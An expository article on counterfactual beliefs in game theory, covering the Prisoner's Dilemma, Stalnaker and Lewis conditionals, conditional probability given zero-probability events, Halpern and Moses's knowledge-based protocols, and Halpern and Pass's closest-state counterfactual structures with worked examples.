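# What an Agent Believes Would Happen If It Deviated: Counterfactual Beliefs, Their Definition and Their Dependence on the Agent's State

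## Games, beliefs and counterfactual conditionals

A counterfactual belief is a belief about what would happen if things were different. People rely on such beliefs whenever they choose. For example, someone who has decided to take the train, and thinks this wise, has some view of how driving would have gone. Game theorists are interested in these beliefs because the result of an act that a player rejects depends on what other players would have done. Philosophers of language and logicians study the "if" sentences that express them.

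### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several agents do. The simplest description of a game lists the players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that is higher the more the player likes the outcome. A strategy is a complete plan of action, which is just a single act when all players move once, at the same time.

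The most famous example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor makes the same offer to two accomplices. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Silence counts as cooperating (with the accomplice) and confession as defecting. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter that he circulated in draft in 2013, uses these payoffs, with Player 1's number first:

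| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a best response to a player's beliefs about the others if no alternative has a higher expected payoff, which is the average payoff weighted by the probability the player assigns to each case. Suppose Player 1 believes that Player 2 will cooperate with probability p. Her expected payoff is 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p if she cooperates and 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1 if she defects. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, and the same holds for Player 2. So if both players choose their best response, each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

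The sum uses the same p on both lines, but Bonanno imagines a Player 1 who believes that Player 2 will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. Bonanno starts from a definition on which a choice is rational if it is optimal given the agent's preferences and beliefs, so her choice is rational. Anyone who wants to call her irrational has to find fault with her belief about what would happen if she defected, which she does not do.

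### What a player believes at a state

A payoff table does not include the players' beliefs, so game theorists add a model of the game. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013), a model has a finite set of states. Each state fully describes one way things could be, specifying each player's strategy and each player's beliefs, which are represented by a probability distribution over the states. Because beliefs are part of the state, a player who is uncertain about the state can also be uncertain about what the others believe.

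At state ω, player i plays the strategy sᵢ(ω) and assigns probabilities Pᵢ(ω) to the states. Players know their own strategy, in the sense that Pᵢ(ω) gives probability 1 to the states where i plays sᵢ(ω). They also know their own beliefs, since Pᵢ(ω) gives probability 1 to the states where i's probabilities are Pᵢ(ω), so they are uncertain only about the other players. Bonanno takes "player i chooses x" to mean that i has irrevocably made up her mind to play x, which makes it fairly natural to assume that she knows her own strategy.

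Here is a small model of the Prisoner's Dilemma that meets both conditions.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's probabilities | Player 2's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | cooperates | cooperates | 0.8 on α, 0.2 on β | 1 on α |
| β | cooperates | defects | 0.8 on α, 0.2 on β | 0.5 on β, 0.5 on γ |
| γ | defects | defects | 1 on γ | 0.5 on β, 0.5 on γ |

At α Player 1 is going to cooperate, is certain of it, and thinks it 80% likely that Player 2 will too. Her expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. Is her choice rational? That depends on what she would get by defecting, and nothing in the model settles this. She does defect at γ, but γ is only another way things could be, and she gives it probability 0. If her defecting would bring about γ, she would get 1, and cooperating is the better choice. If Player 2 would carry on just as before, she would get 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 ×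 1 = 2.6, and cooperating is a mistake. (The second possibility even needs a state that the model lacks, one where she defects and he cooperates.)

Robert Aumann argued in 1995, in a passage that Bonanno reports, that making a decision means choosing among alternatives, and that in a game "you must consider what other people would do if you did something different". Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, use this idea in a rule for playing any game. A player who believes that she is about to use strategy S should do so if she also believes that, were she to use any other strategy, her expected payoff would be no higher. She must therefore consider what would happen if she used a strategy she does not expect to use.

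Much of game theory leaves all of this implicit. The usual definition of a rational choice compares the chosen strategy with the alternatives while holding the player's beliefs about the others constant, as in the calculation with p above. This comparison already involves an assumption about what would happen if the agent deviated, that is, did something other than what it actually does or intends. As Bonanno notes, Hyun Song Shin remarked in 1992 that when game theorists do not mention counterfactuals, the assumptions about them are hidden in the discussion.

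### Three readings of "if"

To dig them up one needs to know what kind of "if" is at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates one contrast with a well-worn pair of sentences about the murder of President Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The first is an indicative conditional, and anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered should accept it. The second is a subjunctive or counterfactual conditional. A person can accept the first and reject the second, for instance because she thinks that a lone assassin killed him and that nobody else was planning to. Most writers call all subjunctive conditionals counterfactuals, although the antecedent (the "if" clause, as opposed to the consequent, which is the rest) need not be false. People sometimes use a subjunctive conditional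 to argue that its antecedent is true. The distinction between subjunctive and counterfactual hardly matters for a player who is sure of her own strategy, since she believes that the antecedent "I deviate" is false.

The material conditional, written A ⊃ B, is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. It is useless for deliberation. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, Halpern and Moses consider a wet match and the sentence "if the match were dry, it would light". Read as a material conditional, the sentence is true simply because the match is not dry. But if the match is also defective, it would not light even if it were dry, so the sentence should be false.

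Player 1 at state α is in the same position with respect to her own defection. She is certain that she will cooperate, so on the material reading she must accept "if I defect, I get 3", "if I defect, I get 1" and even "if I defect, I get a million". She therefore cannot use these conditionals to compare her strategies.

Halpern and Moses show that the same problem arises in the design of computer protocols. A sender process must get one bit to a receiver over a line that delivers every message after exactly five rounds, so sending once is enough. Suppose the sender follows this rule in each round: if it knows that (it stays silent ⊃ the bit will eventually arrive), it stays silent, and otherwise it sends the bit. If the rule leads it to send in some round, then it knows that "I stay silent" is false, because it knows its own protocol. It therefore knows that the material conditional is true,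 and by the rule it should have stayed silent. If instead it never sends, it knows that it is silent and that the bit will never arrive, so the conditional is false and by the rule it should send. No behaviour fits the rule. Halpern and Moses repair the rule by replacing the material conditional with a counterfactual, and knowledge with belief. After one message the sender believes that the bit would arrive even if it sent nothing more, so it stops.

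No truth table can define the counterfactual conditional, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food" is true. "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is false, given what she thought of consumerism. Both have a false antecedent and a false consequent, so any rule based only on the truth of the parts would give them the same truth value.

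### The closest state

In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) considered how a person decides whether to believe a conditional. He extended a suggestion of Frank Ramsey's, in which the person hypothetically adds the antecedent to their stock of beliefs and then sees whether the consequent holds. If they believe the antecedent is false, they must also change whatever other beliefs are necessary to avoid a contradiction. Stalnaker pointed out that there will be more than one way to make these changes. If Player 1 at α supposes that she defects, she has to give up the belief that she will cooperate, but consistency alone does not determine whether she should also give up any of her beliefs about Player 2.

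This is a recipe for believing conditionals. To say when they are true, Stalnaker moved from stocks of belief to possible worlds, which do the same work as the states of a game model. Write A > B for "if A were the case, B would be the case". A selection function f takes an antecedent A and a state ω and returns a state where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from ω. Then

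A > B is true at ω if and only if B is true at f(A, ω).

If A is already true at ω, then f must return ω itself, since no state resembles ω more than ω does. The selections for different antecedents must also be consistent with a single ranking of states by their resemblance to ω. (For impossible antecedents, Stalnaker added an "absurd" world in which everything is true.) This now gives the right answer for the wet match, because in the closest state in which the match is dry, it is still defective and does not light.

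David Lewis developed a similar theory in the same years, in which facts carry over into the hypothetical case unless something rules them out. His example in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* (Lewis 1981) is the claim that he would find a penny if he looked for one in his pocket. If there is a penny there, the claim is true, because states without one are needlessly different from the actual state and he can ignore them. If the pocket is empty, it stays empty in the hypothetical case, so the claim is false.

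Stalnaker assumes there is always a single closest state where A is true, whereas Lewis lets several states tie for closest and counts A > B as true only if B holds at all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* gives the case of a speaker aged 32 who says "if I were older". On Lewis's view, it is false that he would be 35 and also false that he would not be 35, because he is 35 in some of the closest states and not in others. On Stalnaker's view, one of the two must be true, because he is either 35 or not 35 in the single closest state. Stalnaker attributes our reluctance to pick one to vagueness, since it is indeterminate which state counts as closest, much as it can be indeterminate whether a patch of colour is red.

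The gap is narrower than it looks. As Lewis himself observed, a counterfactual is true on his account exactly when it is true on Stalnaker's however one breaks the ties. The dispute has gone on all the same. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking about Worlds*, sides with Stalnaker, on the evidence of how confident people are in such conditionals. (Lewis also worried about antecedents for which there are ever closer states and no closest one, but with finitely many states that cannot happen.)

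In games, it matters whether several states can tie for closest. Suppose that Player 1 considers defecting and that two states tie, one where Player 2 cooperates and one where Player 2 defects. Defecting then has a payoff of 3 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the tie supplies no weights for averaging them. With a single closest state, Player 1 has only one payoff to compare. Halpern and Pass follow Stalnaker, using a closest-state function that returns one state for each agent and each alternative strategy.

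Neither theory does much to determine which states are close. Stalnaker said that his formal conditions fall far short of fixing the selection function. W. V. Quine had illustrated the difficulty by asking whether Caesar, if he had been in charge in Korea, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Lewis concluded from such examples that context, including the speaker's purposes, helps to settle what counts as close. Halpern and Moses, who needed an answer for their protocols, complained that the philosophical literature offers no guidance and supplied their own. Anyone who applies the semantics to a game must also specify which states are close, and much of the disagreement about rational play arises at this step.

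Whether an agent's choice is rational depends on the counterfactuals she believes, even if they are false. Bonanno describes Ann, who wants hot water and faces two taps whose labels, unknown to her, someone has swapped. If she turned on the tap marked "cold", she would get hot water. Still, nobody would call her irrational for turning on the one marked "hot", because she believes that it would give her hot water and the other would not.

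Ann has ordinary grounds for her belief, since taps usually work as labelled. Player 1 at α, by contrast, has to form a view about a situation that she has ruled out. She gives probability 0 to every state in which she defects, so she cannot use the usual formula for conditional probability to work out how likely Player 2 is to cooperate if she defects, because it would require dividing by zero. She still needs such a view, because deliberation, as Stalnaker (1996) observed in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, includes considering situations that the agent knows will never arise. What, then, can an agent believe about a deviation that it is sure it will not make?

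## Why beliefs about a deviation can be undefined

In a standard model of a game, an agent may have no beliefs about a deviation it is sure it will not make. Eduardo Zambrano gave the argument in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Common Knowledge of Rationality in Normal Form Games* (2004). It concerns what a player who plays strategy s at state ω believes about the other players given that she plays a different strategy t.

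1. A state fixes every player's strategy, so at ω she plays s and nothing else.
2. She knows her own strategy, so she plays s at every state that she considers possible at ω.
3. It follows that she does not play t at any state she considers possible.
4. Her beliefs given t are her beliefs about those states, among the ones she considers possible, where she plays t. There are no such states, so she has no such beliefs.

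This also leaves it undefined whether her choice is rational, because s is a best response only if it compares well with t, and we can't make that comparison without the missing beliefs.

*The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno 2020) rejects step 2 by modelling an agent who is still deliberating and considers every available act possible. But game theorists also want to judge the choice of a player who has made up her mind, and step 2 is hard to deny for her. Most of them keep the first three steps and reject the fourth, so they have to get her beliefs about t from another source.

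### Dividing by zero

The same gap is why Player 1, at state α of the Prisoner's Dilemma model, would have to divide by zero in the usual formula for conditional probability:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities* (2019) that the probability of A given B has typically been defined as the ratio P(A and B)/P(B). Let q be the probability Player 1 assigns to Player 2 cooperating, given that Player 1 defects. Because Player 1 is certain that she will cooperate, q is 0/0, which is undefined.

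Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives 0 = q × 0, which is true for every q. Her actual beliefs are therefore compatible with any value of q from 0 to 1, but whether she should cooperate depends on that value. Defecting has an expected payoff of 2q + 1, against 1.6 for cooperating, so cooperating is rational if q is at most 0.3 and a mistake if q is higher.

Some conditional probabilities have a clear value even when the denominator is zero. Alan Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), describes someone who learns that a die has landed odd. She now gives probability 0 to its having landed even, yet the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is surely 1. A less trivial case, which he credits to Borel, is a point chosen at random from the surface of the Earth, treated as a perfect sphere. The equator has no area, so the point has probability 0 of lying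 on it. But if the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2.

Symmetry determines the answer for the sphere, but Player 1 has no comparable way to determine q. She could try taking a limit of small probabilities. Suppose she allows a tiny chance ε that she will defect by mistake, and adds to the model a state δ where she defects and Player 2 cooperates. (At γ, both defect.) If she gives probability xε to δ and (1 − x)ε to γ, the formula gives q = xε/ε = x. This holds however small ε is, so the limit is just the x she started with. Hájek points out a similar problem on the sphere. One can approach the equator through ever thinner strips around it, but strips that are thicker in the west give an answer above 1/2.

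### Keeping the actual beliefs

The usual solution is to evaluate every strategy with the player's actual beliefs about the others, as if she had not deviated. Zambrano calls a player A-rational if her strategy is a best response to those beliefs, a definition that Halpern and Pass call traditional. A-rationality is always defined, because it uses only the payoffs in the table and probabilities the player already has, and doesn't require a state where she deviates. For Player 1 at α, it sets q to 0.8, the probability she actually assigns to Player 2 cooperating, so she is not A-rational.

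Let p be the actual probability that Player 2 cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is rational whenever 2p is at least 2q + 1, that is, whenever p exceeds q by at least one half. The convention sets q equal to p, and this assumption alone ensures that cooperating is never rational.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what q is supposed to measure. If q describes what Player 2 would do if she defected, it is enough that her defecting would not affect him, which is easy to grant when the two act at the same time and out of each other's sight. But q might instead be the belief she would hold in a situation where she defects. In that case her defecting must also tell her nothing about him. This is much less obvious, since she might be cooperating because she trusts him, and a situation in which she defects could well be one in which she has lost that trust. The definition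 of a best response mentions neither condition. (Zambrano also offers definitions of rationality that allow the player's beliefs to change with the deviation.)

### A sender that knows its own program

Halpern and Moses met the same difficulty in their work on communication protocols. On their five-round line, a sender that keeps sending until it knows that the bit has arrived sends five times, although once would do. So the following program looks like an improvement:

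*If you know that the bit will eventually arrive, stay silent; otherwise send it.*

The sender knows its own program, just as the player in Zambrano's argument knows her own strategy. If it sends the bit in some round, it knows that the bit will arrive, so by the program it should have stayed silent. If it never sends the bit, the bit never arrives, so by the program it should send. No behaviour therefore satisfies the program. The fault is easy to miss. Halpern and Moses report that the program was in a draft of *Reasoning about Knowledge*, their 1995 book with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, for several months before they noticed the problem.

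The question is whether the bit would arrive even if the sender stayed silent now. A material conditional can't express this, because "if the sender stays silent, the bit arrives" is true whenever the sender sends, and so is "if the sender stays silent, the bit does not arrive." The same holds whatever follows the "if" clause, so the sender would hold every possible belief about its deviation. Player 1 has the opposite problem, since the ratio formula gives her no belief about her deviation at all.

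Beliefs about a deviation can be undefined when the set of possible runs includes none in which the agent deviates. A run is a complete history of one possible execution. To work out what the sender knows, Halpern and Moses originally consider only runs that its program can generate, and the sender follows the program in all of these. They therefore enlarge the set to include every run that any program could generate in the same setting. The drawback is that the sender no longer knows which program it is following.

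To make up for this, they use ranking functions, which they take from Wolfgang Spohn's 1988 work. A ranking function gives each run a rank of 0, 1, 2 and so on, or infinity, with at least one run at rank 0. Runs with lower ranks are more likely, and very roughly, a run of rank k has probability εᵏ for some small ε. Runs that the program generates get rank 0, and all other runs get a higher rank. An agent believes whatever is true in all the lowest-ranked runs that fit its information. The sender therefore believes that it is following its program, and as long as nobody deviates, its beliefs are true and match what it knew in the smaller set of runs. The larger set also includes runs with deviations, which the sender can consider when it needs to.

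It needs them for the counterfactual. In the closest run where the sender stays silent this round, everything up to now is the same, the sender is silent, and from then on everyone follows the program. (If it was going to be silent anyway, the closest run is the actual one.) The repaired program is:

*If you believe that the bit would eventually arrive even if you stayed silent now, stay silent; otherwise send it.*

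A sender that sends the bit only at time 0 satisfies the program. If it stayed silent at time 0, the bit would never arrive, because it sends at no other time, so the program requires it to send. One round later, the message is on its way and would arrive without another send, so the program requires silence. Halpern and Moses prove that if every message is guaranteed to arrive eventually, even with no limit on the delay, a sender that satisfies the program sends at most one message.

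If the sender's rule changes from "send at time 0" to "send if you have sent nothing so far", it still sends one message on this line, at time 0. But under the new rule, a sender that stayed silent at time 0 would send one round later, and the bit would still arrive. The repaired program therefore requires it to wait. It sends at time 0 instead, so it fails the test that the sender with the original rule passes. The outcome of a deviation thus depends on parts of an agent's program that never show in its actual behaviour.

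Halpern and Moses found a stranger example on an unreliable line, which can lose any finite number of messages but is sure to deliver a message that the sender repeats forever. A sender that simply sends in every round fails the test, because it could skip any single round without harm. They call this a form of the procrastinator's paradox, in which one can always safely leave the dishes for one more day. The problem goes away if the sender sends at time 0 and after that only if it sent in the previous round. This sender also sends in every round, but every message is necessary because it would never send again after skipping one. Halpern and Moses concede that people are unlikely to believe that skipping a task once would make them stop doing it forever.

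### Conditional beliefs as the starting point

Ranking functions are one of several repairs that do not derive conditional beliefs from unconditional ones. Hájek argues that conditional probability is the more basic notion in any case. For example, you can be sure that a coin you believe to be fair has a 1/2 chance of landing heads given that you toss it, even if you have never assigned a probability to tossing it. Several writers, including Spohn and Isaac Levi, go further and hold that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. If they are right, the ratio formula also fails for a deliberating agent, because the denominator, the probability of the act, is undefined rather than zero.

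Popper functions, named after Karl Popper, start from a probability for each pair of a statement and a condition. Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives axioms that amount to the following:

- P(B | B) = 1.
- P(A or A′ | B) = P(A | B) + P(A′ | B) if A and A′ cannot both be true.
- P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C) if A implies B and B implies C.

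An unconditional probability is then a probability given something certain to be true. Substituting such a truth for C in the third axiom gives the ratio formula whenever P(B) is above 0. When P(B) is 0, both sides of the axiom are 0, so any value of P(A | B) satisfies it.

In the three-state model, the first axiom settles Player 1's belief. She defects only at γ, so given that she defects, γ has probability 1. Then q = 0, and it is rational for her to cooperate. But the axiom settles her belief only because the model leaves out δ. With δ included, every q from 0 to 1 satisfies the axioms. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) reports that functions satisfying the axioms can be defined on every sample space, finite or infinite.

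Game theorists often use close relatives of these functions. In a conditional probability system, they may limit the conditions to what a player could learn during the game. A lexicographic probability system is a sequence of probability distributions. Halpern suggests thinking of the sequence as an agent's main hypothesis followed by fallbacks. The agent moves to the next hypothesis after observing something to which the current one gives probability 0. Player 1's main distribution would put 0.8 on α and 0.2 on β, and her fallback would put q on δ and 1 − q on γ. One can also combine the two into a single distribution by giving the fallback an infinitesimal weight, which is positive but smaller than any positive real number. Halpern shows that with finitely many states, the sequence and the single distribution are equivalent for making decisions. Both methods still require someone to choose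 q.

Ranking functions are coarser. If γ has a lower rank than δ, Player 1 believes that Player 2 defects given that she defects. If the two have the same rank, she has no view on what Player 2 does, and no number to compare with 0.3. Ranks are enough for a sender whose test has a yes-or-no answer, but not for a player who needs to weigh payoffs.

The choice of ranks can affect even what the sender should do. Halpern and Moses consider a more ambitious program, under which the sender stays silent if it believes that the receiver would form a correct belief about the bit anyway. Suppose the line delivers within five rounds and the sender always sends at a particular time, whatever the bit's value. If the sender stayed silent, the receiver would be surprised, and what it then believed about the bit would depend on the ranks of the silent runs. If the silent runs where the bit is 0 have a lower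 rank than those where it is 1, the receiver would conclude that the bit is 0. The program would then have a sender with a 0 stay silent, so always sending does not satisfy it. If the ranks are equal, the receiver would have no opinion, so the sender must send. Both agents' actual beliefs are the same in the two cases, because the ranks differ only among runs that neither agent expects.

A conditional belief also depends on whether its "if" is indicative or subjunctive. In *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, Arló Costa ranks the possibilities for someone convinced that Oswald alone killed Kennedy. To accept the indicative "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", she must give a killing by someone else a lower rank than no killing. To accept the subjunctive "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, nobody would have", she must reverse the order. Both rankings have the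 same rank 0, so her actual beliefs do not determine which one to use. According to Arló Costa, Popper functions model indicative supposition, and most causal decision theorists (who judge an act by what it would bring about) think decisions call for the subjunctive kind.

He also finds that some suppositions still lead to incoherence. A person who holds it fixed that somebody killed Kennedy can ask what would have happened if nobody had killed him, but she cannot coherently suppose that nobody did kill him. Conditional on that second supposition, a Popper function gives every statement probability 1, even contradictions. A player who held her own cooperation fixed in the same way would still have no usable belief about defecting.

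If Player 1 does have such a belief, the two kinds of supposition can give her different values of q. If she supposes that she does in fact defect, she might infer that she has lost her trust in Player 2 for some good reason, and put q at 0.1. If she instead considers what he would do if she were to defect, she might conclude that he would carry on as before, and put q at 0.8. Cooperating is rational if q is 0.1 but a mistake if q is 0.8, and the axioms allow both values.

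## Counterfactual structures and the closest-state function

The ratio formula uses the states where Player 1 defects to calculate her beliefs about what would happen if she defected. It fails because she gives all of those states probability 0. Halpern and Pass instead begin with the states she considers possible. For each, they specify what would happen if she switched to defecting there. Her uncertainty about which state she is in then becomes uncertainty about what would happen if she defected.

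### The definition

A finite counterfactual structure for a game consists of:

- a finite set of states;
- a strategy sᵢ(ω) for every player i at every state ω;
- a probability distribution Pᵢ(ω) over the states, for every player i at every state ω, that makes i certain of her own strategy and her own beliefs;
- a closest-state function f, which takes a state ω, a player i and one of i's strategies s′, and returns the state f(ω, i, s′) that would result if i switched to s′ at ω.

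Without f, this is the kind of model that left it open whether Player 1 should cooperate at α. Halpern and Pass place two conditions on f:

1. Player i plays s′ at f(ω, i, s′).
2. If i already plays s′ at ω, then f(ω, i, s′) is ω itself.

So the deviation takes place at the state that f returns, and "switching" to one's current strategy changes nothing. Condition 1 is a special case of a general condition on selection functions, which makes "if A were the case, A would be the case" true for every A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* lists the general condition for selection functions that can return a set of closest states. Like Stalnaker's selection function, f returns exactly one state, so at every state there is a definite answer to what Player 2 would do if Player 1 switched.

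The function f must return a state for every strategy of every player, so the structure needs at least one state where Player 1 defects, though she doesn't have to consider it possible. Zambrano argued that she had no beliefs about defecting because she considered no such state possible, but f can map a state she considers possible to one she doesn't.

The two conditions allow f to change the other players' strategies and beliefs when one player switches. Switching back need not restore the original state. If Player 2 would respond to Player 1's defection by defecting, he might keep defecting even if she went back to cooperating. Halpern and Pass also do not impose Stalnaker's requirement that all selections fit a single ranking of states. Suppose that at α either player's defection would make the other defect too. Under a single ranking, both deviations must lead to the same state, because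 both players defect in each resulting state and neither state can be closer than the other. Halpern and Pass allow two states, which might differ, for example, in what the players believe about each other.

### Moving the probabilities

Write P for the probabilities that player i assigns at ω, and Pᶜ for her counterfactual belief about switching to s′. Halpern and Pass define it as follows:

Pᶜ(ω′) = the sum of P(ω″) over all states ω″ for which f(ω″, i, s′) = ω′.

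The formula moves the probability of each state she considers possible to that state's image under f. If several states have the same image, their probabilities add up. The formula involves no division, so it is defined even though P gives probability 0 to her playing s′.

Pᶜ is always a probability distribution, because its values are never negative and sum to 1. They sum to 1 because f sends each state to exactly one state, so adding up Pᶜ over all states counts each P(ω″) exactly once. By condition 1, the player is certain under Pᶜ that she would be playing s′. If she is already playing s′, then by condition 2 f maps every state she considers possible to itself, so Pᶜ is the same as P. A player who has the same actual beliefs at two states also has the same counterfactual beliefs at both.

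In the Prisoner's Dilemma model, Player 1 at α assigns probability 0.8 to α, where both players cooperate, and 0.2 to β, where only she cooperates. We add a state δ, where she defects and Player 2 cooperates, and assume that her defecting would not affect his choice. Then f maps α to δ, and β to γ, where both defect. Under her counterfactual belief, δ has probability 0.8 and γ has probability 0.2, so q, the probability that Player 2 would cooperate if she defected, is 0.8.

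Halpern and Pass use finite sets of states for simplicity. Their results also hold for countable sets, whose states can be listed as a first, a second and so on, because the sum in the formula is still well defined. With uncountably many states, every state might have probability 0, so one would have to assign probabilities to sets of states and make sure that f is compatible with them. Player 2 might hold any of uncountably many probability distributions over Player 1's strategies, so a countable structure cannot represent a Player 1 who considers all of them possible.

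Philosophers call this way of moving probabilities imaging, which Lewis proposed for subjunctive suppositions in general. Schwarz, in *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, gives an example of how it differs from ordinary conditional probability. Someone believes that the government bailed out the banks and that some of them would otherwise have gone bankrupt. She also thinks that if there was in fact no bailout, the government must have fooled everyone into believing in one, and the banks survived anyway. Her conditional probability of bankruptcies given no bailout is therefore low, because it uses only the states without a bailout. Imaging moves the probability of the states with a bailout to the closest states without one, where banks fail, so the resulting probability of bankruptcies is high.

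The method is still in use. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, add selection functions to a model of what people have reason to believe, because the model's standard treatment of conditional belief works poorly when the agent knows the condition is false.

### When a choice is rational

Let uᵢ be player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ(ω′) the strategies of everyone else at ω′. Halpern and Pass call i rational at ω if, for every alternative strategy s′,

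Σ P(ω′) · uᵢ(sᵢ(ω), s₋ᵢ(ω′)) ≥ Σ Pᶜ(ω′) · uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ(ω′)),

where both sums run over all states ω′. The left side is the payoff she expects from the strategy she is playing, using her actual beliefs. The right side is the payoff she expects from switching, using her counterfactual belief. A-rationality, the traditional definition, uses P on both sides.

One can also compute the right side without working out Pᶜ first. For each state she considers possible, take the payoff she would get at its image, and weight it by the probability of the original state:

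Σ P(ω′) · uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ(f(ω′, i, s′))).

For Player 1 at α, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.6. With δ included, there are four ways for f to treat her defection at the two states that she considers possible:

| Image of α | Image of β | q | Expected payoff of defecting | Is cooperating rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | δ | 1 | 3 | no |
| δ | γ | 0.8 | 2.6 | no |
| γ | δ | 0.2 | 1.4 | yes |
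| γ | γ | 0 | 1 | yes |

If Player 1 defected, Player 2 would cooperate in the first row and defect in the last, whatever he is actually going to do. In the second row he would still do what he is actually going to do, and in the third he would do the opposite. Player 1's actual beliefs and the payoffs are the same in all four rows.

### Two firms and a leak

Halpern and Pass introduce their theory with two large firms, each of which can cooperate with the other or sue it. Suing brings a small gain, and being sued costs a lot. If the gain is 1 and the cost is 100, the payoffs are as follows, with firm 1's first:

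| | Firm 2 cooperates | Firm 2 sues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 cooperates** | 0, 0 | −100, 1 |
| **Firm 1 sues** | 1, −100 | −99, −99 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each firm gains 1 by suing, whatever the other does. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board first, and the decision might leak. Suppose firm 1 thinks that a leak has probability 0.02 and that firm 2 would respond to news of a lawsuit by suing too.

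The structure needs two states, L and N, where both firms cooperate. Firm 1 assigns probability 0.02 to L and 0.98 to N. If firm 1 switched to suing at L, its decision would leak and firm 2 would sue as well, so f sends L to a state L′ where both sue. If firm 1 switched at N, its decision would stay secret and firm 2 would go on cooperating, so f sends N to a state N′ where only firm 1 sues.

Firm 1's counterfactual belief gives 0.02 to L′ and 0.98 to N′. Its expected payoff from suing is therefore

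0.02 × (−99) + 0.98 × 1 = −1.

If the agent sued, it would gain 1 for certain and lose 100 with probability 0.02, for an expected payoff of 1 − 2 = −1. Cooperating gives 0, so cooperating is rational. The same holds for any leak probability above 0.01, which is the gain from suing divided by the loss from being sued.

Firm 1 cooperates although it is certain that firm 2 will cooperate too. Under the traditional definition, firm 1 would use that same belief to evaluate both cooperating and suing, so suing would have a payoff of 1 and would be the only rational choice.

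*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) does the same calculation without states. It gives a player a separate belief for each pair of an intended strategy and a strategy she might deviate to. If she thinks the other player would detect her deviation with probability d, her belief about what he would do is a mixture, with weight 1 − d on what she expects him to do anyway and weight d on his response to the deviation. The paper applies this to a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b. Suppose she believes that he will cooperate with probability p, but would defect if he detected her defection. She expects pb − c from cooperating and (1 − d)pb from defecting, so cooperating is better if dpb is greater than c.

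With b = 100 and c = 1, this is the firms' game with 99 added to every payoff, which does not affect any comparison. With d = 0.02, the condition becomes p > 0.5, so firm 1 only needs to think firm 2 is more likely than not to cooperate. If firm 2 is going to sue anyway, a leak can do no further harm, so the threat of a leak matters only to the extent that firm 1 expects cooperation.

The leak could instead be treated as part of the game, with extra moves where each firm hears the news and can change its plan, but Halpern and Pass found several difficulties with this approach. A firm's new plan might leak in turn, so strategies would have to cover an endless series of leaks and responses. The game would also have to specify the probability of each leak. And it would be unclear what a firm "intends" to do if it can revise its decision after a leak, or because it suspects that the other firm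 has changed its plans. Nigel Howard had tried something similar in the 1960s by having players choose rules for responding to each other's strategies, then rules for responding to those rules, and so on without end. Using f keeps the game at its original two strategies per firm.

The drawback is that f stipulates firm 2's response, whereas a game with extra moves could derive it from firm 2's interests. The stipulation is at least plausible in this example, since a firm that learns it is being sued does better by suing (−99 against −100). But f could equally well be defined so that firm 2 responds by cooperating.

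### A definite state or a lottery

Halpern and Pass use a function f that always returns a definite state, and they acknowledge that this looks incompatible with an example involving a 2% chance. One could instead have a single cooperative state K and let f return L′ with probability 0.02 and N′ with probability 0.98. They defend their choice by arguing that a sufficiently rich description of a state can include whatever determines how the other players would respond.

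They later proved that this always works. For every structure with a probabilistic closest-state function, there is one with a deterministic function where the same claims hold. The proof splits states as follows:

1. Find a state where f returns several possible results for some switch.
2. Replace the state by one copy for each result, with the same strategies and beliefs as the original, and let f send each copy to its own result.
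3. Wherever a player gave the original state some probability, divide it among the copies in proportion to the probabilities of the results.
4. Repeat until no such state is left.

Applying this to K produces L and N. The probabilities 0.02 and 0.98, which were part of f, are now part of the firms' beliefs. Splitting α or β into copies with different images can likewise produce values of q for Player 1 other than the four in the table.

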